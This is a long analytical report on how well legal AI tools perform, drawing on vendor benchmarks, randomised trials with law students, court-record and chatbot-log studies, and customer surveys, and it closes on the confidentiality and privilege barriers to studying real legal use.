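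The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) from October, covered legal research. ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers from one US firm answered the same 200 questions on US law. This time, lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The specialist products scored 76% to 78%, ChatGPT 74% and the lawyers 69%.

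These percentages are averages of partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the all-pass rates of newer benchmarks. An answer with minor legal errors could still earn two of the three points for accuracy. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at about 80%. The specialist products scored an average of six percentage points higher on sources, probably because they searched legal databases while ChatGPT searched the web.

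Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by nine points on average. These margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall (three-quarters of 31 minus a quarter of nine), but their lead in the overall scores was between five and nine points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

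### Whether the lawyer baseline was fair

The lawyers in both reports had plenty of time, and those in the October test had experience of legal research. They received the same instructions as the AI tools, which was fair in one sense. But lawyers can normally ask why the client wants the answer and how much detail to give, and these lawyers couldn't. They tended to write short answers, and the graders compared these with model answers from large firms, which often contained more.

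One published example was the question of whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations and trade associations. It generally does not, with exceptions for organisations that serve their members' financial interests. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers cited the statute and one case and scored 18%. Brevity explains some of the low score, since a client could have got the rest with a follow-up question. But the lawyers also made a real error, because the case they cited was a poor authority.

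On another question, about whether California law lets an investor cancel a deal if a "sponsor" sold through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products scored between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities sales, while some products answered as if the question were about real estate.

The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero, which Vals AI mentions only in passing. A zero for accuracy means the answer was wrong in substance or missing. Some of the products' zeros were technical failures, which are harmless because the user can see that no answer arrived. The other zeros matter more to a lawyer than a few points in the average score, because a wrong answer, however full, is much more likely to lead to a sanction than a short, correct one.

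The baseline is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary lawyer writes when given only a question and no chance to clarify it. It is probably too low for a specialist.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a much stronger group, 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools. The professors wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student. The two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall. They marked 3.53% of the AI answers as likely to mislead a student, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

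Longer answers tended to win, which again favoured the AI. But the AI answers won more often than a statistical model based on length and style predicted, so those features did not explain the whole advantage. The share of answers marked as harmful ranged from 1% for the best professor to nearly 40% for the worst, so the AI systems easily beat the average professor but only about equalled the best one.

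Access to the course textbook gave NotebookLM no clear advantage. Even on questions that the book answered, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini, which didn't have the book. That may be because first-year contract law, like the landmark cases, is well covered in the text that models train on.

### Which products stay out of the tests

Vals AI lets any company withdraw its product before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from all its February tasks and stayed only in the later research study. Harvey withdrew from the task of searching company filings, and vLex, which then owned Vincent AI, withdrew from the chronology task. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would read the LexisNexis withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign of bad results.

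Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders, including LexisNexis, were missing from the October benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major company took part and then did not want its results made public.

The right to withdraw biases the published scores upwards, because a company with a bad result has the strongest reason to use it. A company might also have good reasons to withdraw, such as a test that used its product in the wrong way. The average of 74% to 78% describes four products whose makers were willing to have their results published. Without the right to withdraw, fewer companies might have taken part, and buyers would have had even less information. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

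Independent testers have partly filled the gap for other kinds of work. Ballard describes a September 2025 study in which LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, tested 13 tools that draft contracts. Some of the tools produced more reliable first drafts than in-house lawyers who averaged ten years' experience. General chatbots did about as well as the legal products, which stood out mainly for practical features such as working inside Microsoft Word.

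Thomson Reuters tests its own products with CoCoBench, a set of several hundred tasks. The company says in Alexander (2026), *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, that more than 100 legal experts and over 15,000 hours of work went into it. In one task, a client sends a complaint accusing it of breaking competition law, and the system must research the claims and write a memo on possible defences. Scoring includes checking whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it.

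*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) gives the company's results on 50 of these tasks, which the company estimates would take a lawyer six hours each. CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys judged its work better than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. On the other 60% or so, its work was no better than the reference answer and may have been worse. The eight minutes don't include the time a lawyer would need to check the memo.

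Thomson Reuters tested its own product, using tasks and reference answers it wrote, and chose which results to publish. The design looks careful, and a score of 40% against an expert's finished answer would be impressive if an outsider confirmed it. But the company's 2024 figure of 90% for Westlaw is a reason to wait for that confirmation.

### Trials with law students

To find out whether lawyers work better with an AI product, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without it and compare their work, because testing the product alone can't show this. Nearly all such trials on set legal tasks have used law students.

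Choi and colleagues ran the first of these tests in the summer of 2023, with 60 students at the University of Minnesota. Each student did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer: drafting a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. After several hours of training, they could use GPT-4 for some tasks but no AI for others. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI. With GPT-4, the average grades for the four tasks changed by +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07 on a 4.0 scale, all less than the difference between a B and a B+. The time savings were much clearer, ranging from 11.8% to 32.1%. Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained the most.

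The next trial found larger improvements in quality. The working paper *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool on 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan: Vincent AI, a legal product with retrieval, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, and graders assessed accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex provided their tools free.

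LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that in the working paper's trial, o1-preview raised the quality of work on four of the six tasks by 10% to 28%, and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Most of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, which matters because better prose can make an error harder to notice. Neither tool improved the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. Ballard notes that this was the only task for which students received a template, so they had less to gain from AI.

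The productivity figures need more caution. The working paper put the gains as high as 140%, and the published article gives a range of 50% to 130%. But a student whose work was 28% better and took 28% less time would have been only 78% more productive (1.28 divided by 0.72). The researchers may have averaged each student's ratio of quality to time, and a few very fast students could then have raised the average a lot.

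Hallucinations were rare in the finished work. Work done with o1-preview contained 11, and work done with Vincent AI contained three, about as many as work done without AI. If all 127 students finished their tasks, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, or roughly four hallucinations per 100 pieces for o1-preview and one per 100 for Vincent AI. Magesh and colleagues found rates many times higher for research products, but they counted errors in raw output, used a broad definition and chose difficult questions. The students could catch mistakes before handing in their work, and some probably did.

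### The form of help, and ten minutes of training

Two other trials suggest that how people use a tool can matter as much as whether they have it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to work through. Some got AI-written summaries, some got complaints in which AI had highlighted important passages, some got both, and some got neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries made no difference. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with only highlighting.

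This is probably because highlighting takes the reader straight to the original words, whereas a careful reader of a summary still has to check it against the complaint. But with highlighting, a reader may skip an important passage that the software failed to mark, and the quality measures in a short trial might not detect that.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, had 164 law students take an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same choice plus about ten minutes of training. Among students with access, 26% of the untrained and 41% of the trained used the model. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades.

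Chen and Bao think training worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, though they stress that the estimate is uncertain. It is hard to believe that this was the whole effect, because training added only 15 users per 100 students. Those new users would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or nearly two letter grades. Training probably also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or improved their exam technique, or the true effect is smaller than 0.27. For a law firm, the safer lesson is that buying licences does not mean people will use the tool, or use it well.

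### From students to practising lawyers

The main strength of these trials is random assignment, which means that the tool itself caused the difference, at least on average and on those tasks. If a survey finds that lawyers who use AI work faster, those lawyers may have been faster to begin with. Students are also a reasonable stand-in for first-year associates, who do similar work and were students a few months earlier.

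Law students are an imperfect stand-in for experienced lawyers. Choi and colleagues found that AI improved the weakest students' work the most, which suggests that a good lawyer would gain less in quality, though it saved everyone about the same amount of time. A newer Minnesota trial, in which about 100 students did four tasks, suggests something similar. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, but according to TaxProf Blog, using AI early on tended to improve weak first drafts and make the best ones worse. An expert who starts from a competent AI draft may produce more ordinary work than they would have written alone.

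The tools have also changed. GPT-4 and o1-preview are several generations old, and Vincent AI now belongs to Clio. Vals AI tested a version of CoCounsel from August 2024. Since then, Thomson Reuters has built its own model, which it planned to add to CoCounsel's document review feature in August 2026, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). Current tools would almost certainly produce better drafts than the ones in these trials. It is harder to guess whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors, since readers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them.

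The set tasks also leave out much of what makes live matters difficult. The researchers chose the facts and the question in advance, no client changed their mind halfway through, and no opposing lawyer was looking for mistakes. A student who handed in a false citation lost some marks, whereas a lawyer who files one may have to explain it to a judge. The students could also decide how much to check, but a lawyer who signs a court filing has to be sure of every authority in it, and reading a dozen cases could use up most of the time the tool saved.

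## Evidence from real legal work

The evidence closest to live legal work comes from tests that use real case files or lawyers' own questions. Researchers have also looked for AI-written text in court records, read people's conversations with chatbots and asked law firms how much time AI saves them. None of these studies follows an AI-assisted draft to the end of a client's case, partly because client files are confidential.

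### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If a defendant never answers a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a trial. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Some of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law requires a debt buyer to document its claim, for example by showing when the defendant last paid and who has owned the debt since. With nobody arguing the other side, court staff have to catch any mistakes. They review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

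In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court to test an AI assistant for this job. They collected 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. The files are public records and average about 55 pages. Three trained law students independently checked each case against guidelines the team had developed with judges and court attorneys, and the students' majority view, not the court's decision, became the reference label.

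By that standard, the court should have refused judgment altogether in 4% of the cases, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. If the 4% held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. In 10% of the cases it should have awarded less money, and in 32% it should have made the plaintiff correct the paperwork first. The labels are open to dispute, though. Before the third student voted, agreement on the five requirements that at least one case failed ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.77, roughly the same as among the attorneys who graded Legal Research Bench.

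The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used retrieval-augmented generation with an extra safeguard. The model first copied out the passages relevant to a requirement. Software then searched the case file for each passage and discarded any it couldn't find. The model wrote its recommendation only after this check, which should catch invented quotations, although the model could still misread a real one.

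The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The assistant helped most when the answer was in a long set of exhibits. For example, the error rate fell from 22% to 12% when students judged whether the plaintiff could show the date of the last payment and had sued in time.

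Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In 11 reviews where the right answer was to refuse judgment, students with the assistant refused nine times and students without it refused eight times. The assistant helped more when a plaintiff had asked for too much money. Students with it caught 17 of 18 such errors, and students without it caught 11.

The students added only about one percentage point to the roughly 93% that the assistant would have scored alone. They corrected most of its mistakes, so they must also have overruled it fairly often when it was right. A few times, they accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that students working without AI had judged correctly.

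More time and a checklist may matter as much as the AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court granted all six. The students without AI caught most such defects, but they had a checklist of requirements, ten minutes per case instead of four, and good reason to expect errors. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have raised accuracy.

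The files were real, but the court had already decided the cases, so nothing the students did affected a debtor. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study inside the court. It could show whether staff with thousands of cases still open the cited pages after several months, or start to accept whatever the assistant recommends.

### Public defenders' questions in New Jersey

In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 questions to NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs. The evaluation found problems in 66% of the answers, mainly invented citations or incorrect references to the briefs, failure to deal with the finer points of the law, and answers that were incomplete, wordy or off the subject.

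The 66% counts a long-winded answer the same as one with an invented case, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Stammbach and colleagues don't report the number of answers with each problem, a comparison with lawyers' answers, or the version of NotebookLM the defenders used. In the law professors' blind comparison, NotebookLM easily beat the average professor on first-year contract questions. State criminal procedure is probably harder for a model, and a small set of briefs may not have contained some of the answers. Still, Stammbach and colleagues' test is one of the few published ones in which practising lawyers supplied the kind of questions they face at work.

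The office worked with the researchers to build a search tool for its own archive, which includes 2,896 appellate briefs from the past 25 years. The tool returns passages from the briefs, and a model writes only a short summary of each case to help the reader choose, because the office decided not to let a model answer legal questions. Over three rounds of testing, defenders entered 194 queries, and of the passages they rated, they marked 66% as relevant. An irrelevant passage takes seconds to skip and is less of a risk than an invented citation, which could end up in a brief.

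The project also gives a reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to practice. Defenders asked questions like "Is consent to search valid if the motor vehicle stop was illegal?" and searched for particular citations and reusable arguments. Existing test sets often recycle bar exam questions or link quotations to the text around them. When Stammbach and colleagues trained search models on such sets, the models got worse at finding what defenders wanted. The models improved when trained on examples modelled on defenders' own queries.

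Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* All had tried AI, but 59% had never used it professionally. They saw the most promise in using it to sort through evidence, such as large sets of digital records, rather than for legal research.

### AI-written text in federal complaints

Court records cover far more cases than any experiment, but they don't show how the parties wrote their filings. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for AI-written text in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They took 200 federal civil complaints per year for 2019 to 2026 from CourtListener, a free online archive, and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

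False alarms can't explain this rise, because Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. An earlier evaluation cited by Shah and Levy found that Pangram missed 0.5% to 3.8% of AI-written texts. It may miss more in legal practice, because lawyers can rewrite AI drafts before filing them. The 2026 figure comes from 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 24%.

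The 18% also does not show how many lawyers use AI. The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by self-represented litigants, and Shah and Levy do not report separate rates. The archive leans towards cases with lawyers because its documents come from volunteers, who are mostly attorneys, journalists and researchers. If self-represented litigants use AI more, the true share of AI-written complaints is higher than 18%. A lawyer who used AI to find cases but wrote the complaint unaided would not be counted. Shah and Levy also did not check whether the citations in the flagged complaints were correct.

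*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) comes closer to measuring results, but only for people without lawyers. It uses 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, most of them matched to court data on how the cases ended. Rather than use a commercial detector, Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so the useful figure is the increase over that baseline. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely rather than on a court form.

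The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did no better in court. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment (6.4%), compared with 8.4% of the others, but that difference means little with so few flagged cases.

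The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made the complaints worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to turn to a chatbot because no lawyer will take them on. The flagged plaintiffs were also more often first-time filers, and many recent cases were still open. The figures suggest that extra citations don't keep a weak claim from being dismissed, but Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the cited cases existed or supported the argument. Citations that failed either test might explain some of the dismissals.

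Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Of those resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI became common and 63% afterwards. This is compatible with a gap of 7.5 points in about 14% of complaints, which would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. Self-represented cases' share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, has changed much more, rising from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) estimates a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, though this estimate does not depend on those benchmarks.

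According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy's paper offers a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer, and perhaps win. The evidence on winning is thin, because clear wins stayed below 1% of quickly resolved cases. But settlements in such cases rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the plaintiffs who settled probably got money or a concession they would not have got without filing, even if the average case was no stronger than before.

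### What people ask chatbots, and whether they check

Chat logs record what people ask, but most of the questions seem to come from people handling their own problems. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) analyzes 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public archive of chatbot logs. A model labelled the conversations, and two reviewers with backgrounds in computer science checked 200 of the labels. In 71.1% of the 1,367 conversations with legal content, users asked for practical or personal guidance. They most often wanted advice on rights and options, as in "Can my landlord evict me for this?", while document review was the main request in only 1.4%.

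The sample can't show how common legal questions are, because Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately included as many conversations that looked legal as ones that didn't. It also can't show whether the chatbot's advice was any good, because they wanted to study how people ask questions and removed the chatbot's replies before the analysis.

In a Czech experiment from May to July 2023, Frank Bold, a group that includes a law firm and a free legal advice centre, let the public put legal questions to a GPT-4 system that searched the group's own guides and articles. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 users. About 65% asked for information about the law and 35% for advice on what to do. The split is approximate because a model sorted the queries and nobody checked its work. Kuk and Harasta state that they did not assess the accuracy of the answers.

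About 70% of the queries contained no facts about the user's situation, and half were no longer than 117 characters. This supports Lou and Shin's objection to benchmarks in which a lawyer has already sorted the facts. The facts were missing partly because the system took one question at a time and could not ask for more details. Many users also wanted only a general explanation, which needs no facts about their situation.

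Neither set of logs shows what people did with the answers. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked for this on Reddit and found 153 first-person accounts of using AI on one's own legal matter between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% mentioned an independent check of the output. In 15 accounts, the writer checked by asking another model, which may repeat the first one's mistake. Separately, in 30 of the discussions, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while there was still time to act on their replies.

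The true rate of checking is probably higher than 17.3%, since people don't describe everything they did in a post. Those who post may also differ from other users, because a dramatic win or a disaster makes a better story. Owens and colleagues recorded whether writers reported a good or bad result but couldn't confirm it. The posts are good evidence that some people act on AI advice because it sounds like a lawyer's, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many do. They are even weaker evidence about lawyers, who can look up a case and have a professional duty to do so.

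### Hours saved at Harvey's customers

The most detailed figures on law firms come from RSGI, a research and advisory company that independently carried out two studies of Harvey's customers. Harvey commissioned both. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI releases first-of-its-kind study* (2025) reports that RSGI interviewed 29 law firms and 11 corporate legal teams for the first study. Legal IT Insider's *The Impact of Legal AI* reports that the heaviest users at law firms saved 36.9 hours a month and standard users saved 15.7.

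The second study covered 60 firms and 27 corporate teams between April and June 2026. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) reports that the heaviest users at law firms were by then saving an average of 11 hours a week, up from 8.5 six months earlier. Of all respondents, 68% were using AI agents built on Harvey, and 21% of the law firms were using more than 50 agents.

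The customers supplied these numbers themselves, and RSGI stresses that the time savings are mostly unaudited estimates, as *Legal AI is embedding fast* notes. The first sample also favoured satisfied customers, since it would not include those who had tried Harvey and given it up. Two-thirds of the participants had used Harvey for more than a year, and a Harvey executive explained that it made no sense to include clients who had only just bought it.

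In the second study, 61% of law firms said they had raised the efficiencies from Harvey with clients, but only 4% of corporate legal teams said their law firms had done so. The corporate teams were not necessarily clients of the firms surveyed, so both figures could be accurate. Still, a gap that large suggests that at least one side remembers these conversations badly, or that the firms counted passing remarks and the clients did not.

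Even an accurate count of hours saved doesn't measure whether the work was correct, and skipping the checks makes the savings look better. Suppose a research memo takes six hours by hand. With AI, a lawyer gets a draft in 15 minutes and needs three hours to read the cited cases. That saves two and three-quarter hours, or five and three-quarters if the lawyer sends the memo out without reading the cases. If someone discovers a month later that a cited case was invented, the hours spent dealing with it probably won't count against the original saving.

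The number of log-ins has the same weakness. A lawyer may open the tool repeatedly because it works well or because its earlier answers were useless. Heavy use over many months is some evidence of value, since experienced lawyers would presumably abandon a tool that was wrong most of the time. Every law firm in the first study said its lawyers would be upset or disappointed to lose Harvey. But a tool could be that popular and still misdescribe one case in fifty, and users who didn't check its answers wouldn't know about the errors.

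RSGI also reports that 77% of firms in the second study justify the cost of Harvey by pointing to better outcomes. Harvey's *The Accelerating Impact of Legal AI* presents this as a shift from measuring usage to measuring results, but the outcomes are reported by the customers themselves. Neither Harvey's summary nor Legal IT Insider's article describes a comparison with similar matters handled without AI, or any review of finished work for errors.

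### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies hold the largest record of real use, but they publish only summaries. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* used August 2025 data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Lawyers' tasks made up a share of Claude conversations 0.7 times as large as lawyers' share of the US workforce. For writers, the ratio was 12. The figure for lawyers leaves out their use of other AI products and is more than a year old, so it does not show that lawyers avoid AI.

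Anthropic counts tasks rather than people. It matches each conversation to the occupation that normally does that kind of work, so a tenant drafting a letter to a landlord could count as legal work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) says it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. The report's main text gives no separate figure for law.

Anthropic publishes a measure of how often Claude succeeds at a task, which it gets by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). This method may work for a program that visibly fails to run. It is much less reliable for a legal memo, because a false citation that the user never questioned would leave no sign of failure in the transcript. Someone would have to look up the case to find the error.

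The table lists what each source measured.

| Source | Use | Accuracy | Detection of errors | Client outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Trial on closed cases | Yes, against majority labels | Yes | No |
| Stammbach and colleagues | Defenders' test queries | Share of answers with problems | No | No |
| Shah and Levy | AI text in complaints | No | No | All self-represented cases, with or without AI |
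| Cohen-Sasson | AI-like text in complaints | No | No | Dismissals and wins, self-represented only |
| Mohseni and Spanakis | Types of request | No | No | No |
| Kuk and Harasta | Types of request | No | No | No |
| Owens and colleagues | Users' own accounts | No | Only whether users mention checking | Self-reported |
| RSGI, in Legal IT Insider | Hours saved, agents | No | No | Customers' opinions |
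| Anthropic | Types of task | Claude's own estimate | No | No |

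## Why real legal use is rarely studied

A law firm's files contain nearly everything these studies lack: the prompts, the model's drafts, the lawyers' corrections and the result for the client. Professional duties and contracts prevent firms from sharing most of those files with researchers. Even with access, researchers could not settle every question, because lawyers often disagree about the right answer.

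### Client confidentiality

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, forbids lawyers to reveal information relating to a client's case without the client's informed consent. The rule has exceptions, but none for research. It covers harmless facts as well as secrets, so it applies to almost everything in a prompt about a live matter. Lawyers may disclose what the client's own work requires, so a firm can use an outside AI product with suitable safeguards. Sending the same prompts to a university doesn't help the client, so the firm would have to ask for permission, which the client has little reason to give.

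Confidentiality limited even the New Jersey public defenders' project, in which the office was a willing partner. Stammbach and colleagues could not release the office's data, so they built a substitute from 856 publicly available documents, including 505 appellate briefs. They kept 170 of the defenders' real queries, dropping any that contained personal information, and marked 543 passages as relevant. Eight search models ranked in a similar order on the private and public sets (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order), so the public set is good enough for choosing a search model. But it probably makes searching look easier than it is, because the researchers also dropped queries for which their automatic filters found no relevant passage.

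Researchers could remove names instead of asking for consent. Stammbach and colleagues had a language model do this for the public set, and it made about 147,000 replacements. They read 25 paragraphs that the model had left unchanged and found nothing that identified a party. But even if the model had missed something in one such paragraph in ten, a sample of 25 would show no misses about 7% of the time. That risk is tolerable for documents already public, but few firms would accept it for a client's private papers. The facts can also identify a client without any names, as with a takeover at a known price in a small industry. A researcher who makes those facts vaguer may remove what made the legal question hard.

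### Privilege and trial preparation

A client who agrees to take part in a study could lose some legal protection for confidential material. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent, but the client can lose that right by showing them to an outsider. The work product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. This protection is harder to lose, although a court can override it if the opponent has a strong enough need. If a court treated a researcher as an outsider, the opponent might be able to obtain some of the prompts that a firm shared for a study.

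In 2026 courts began to rule on whether these protections cover prompts written by clients and self-represented litigants, and they have disagreed. *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) concerned an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents of the exchanges. Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that neither protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and the privacy policy Heppner had accepted allowed Anthropic to train on his conversations and disclose them to third parties. His lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, so the reports were not their work product either. If he typed in privileged information from his lawyers, that information lost its protection too.

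In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a New York state court reached the opposite result for John Recchio, who had no lawyer. The plaintiffs had sent OpenAI a subpoena for the prompts, uploads and outputs he used to prepare his filings. The court cancelled the subpoena, adopting a Colorado federal court's reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X* that a company's collection of user data does not remove all expectation of privacy. The protection covers only material prepared solely for litigation, and an opponent can still get that material by showing a substantial need for it and no other way to obtain it without undue hardship.

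The two results are partly compatible, since Recchio acted as his own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and used Claude without their direction. But the judges also disagreed about whether a provider's data collection destroys confidentiality, and other courts have added to the split. *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), an article from the US law firm Spencer Fane, describes a Texas ruling that protected a businessman's ChatGPT conversations even though he had lawyers. The ruling relied on a state rule that covers a party's own preparation.

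None of these rulings concerned prompts that a lawyer wrote. Lawyers' prompts should have the strongest claim to protection, since the work product doctrine exists mainly to shield lawyers' thinking. A federal court in California had already protected some in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024. Rakoff suggested that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had told the client to use it. Researchers are therefore probably least likely to see the prompts that would reveal the most about legal practice.

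Court orders can also restrict documents that came from the other side. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*, a post for the legal software company Everlaw, reports that a Colorado court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it. Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026) describes an order that kept all documents exchanged in one case out of open-loop tools. A researcher who ran an old case file through ten models might break an order like this, even with the client's consent.

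Waiting until a case ends doesn't help, because privilege normally outlasts the case. Researchers can instead use public court files, as Worledge and colleagues did in Los Angeles, or have lawyers work on invented matters. A firm could also hire the researchers as its own consultants, bound to secrecy, and let them publish only totals. That might preserve the privilege, but the courts that ruled on prompts in 2026 did not consider such an arrangement.

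### What vendors can see, and what testers can publish

Legal AI companies' contracts often limit what they may do with customers' prompts, even though access to every prompt might otherwise make these companies better placed to study their products. Harvey's *Platform Agreement* separates "usage data" from customers' prompts, outputs and documents. Customers own the prompts and outputs, and Harvey may process prompts and documents to provide the service or fix technical problems. It may use the usage data to improve its products, but may share it freely with outsiders only after combining and anonymising it.

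Harvey's published list of the usage data it collects includes how often each user logs in, how many prompts they submit, what type of document they upload and from where, and which features they click on. Harvey also records the names and descriptions of workflows that customers build themselves. If a firm had a workflow called "Change-of-control review", Harvey could count from this data how often lawyers ran it, but not how often it missed a clause.

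Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) allow the company to use customers' prompts and outputs, but not their uploaded documents, to evaluate whether the AI works well. Thomson Reuters could therefore check real answers for errors. It promises to filter out prompts and outputs that may contain confidential or identifying information, which protects clients but skews the sample. The filter would probably remove a page of facts about a client's dispute but keep a question like "What is the limitation period for fraud in Ohio?", so the remaining questions are likely to be shorter and easier than average. The terms don't require the company to publish what it finds.

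Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, bans publishing "benchmarks or performance information" in its *Master Services Agreement*. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell legal AI tools, have milder terms. Harvey's main agreement has no such ban, and neither does its *Acceptable Use Policy*, though the policy does forbid using the service to build a competing product. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) limits customers to the "intended use" of the AI features, which may or may not cover testing. Other parts of a customer's contract may add restrictions.

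Other terms still make independent testing slow. Harvey forbids automated scraping of output, so a tester without special permission may have to copy out hundreds of answers by hand. Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service*, which cover free trials, allow use only for the customer's business purposes and let Harvey end a trial that it thinks is not in good faith. An academic study might not meet those terms. For these two vendors, getting permission to use the product seems a bigger obstacle than any rule against publishing. Thomson Reuters, for example, turned down the Stanford researchers three times.

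### Records that could be used against the firm

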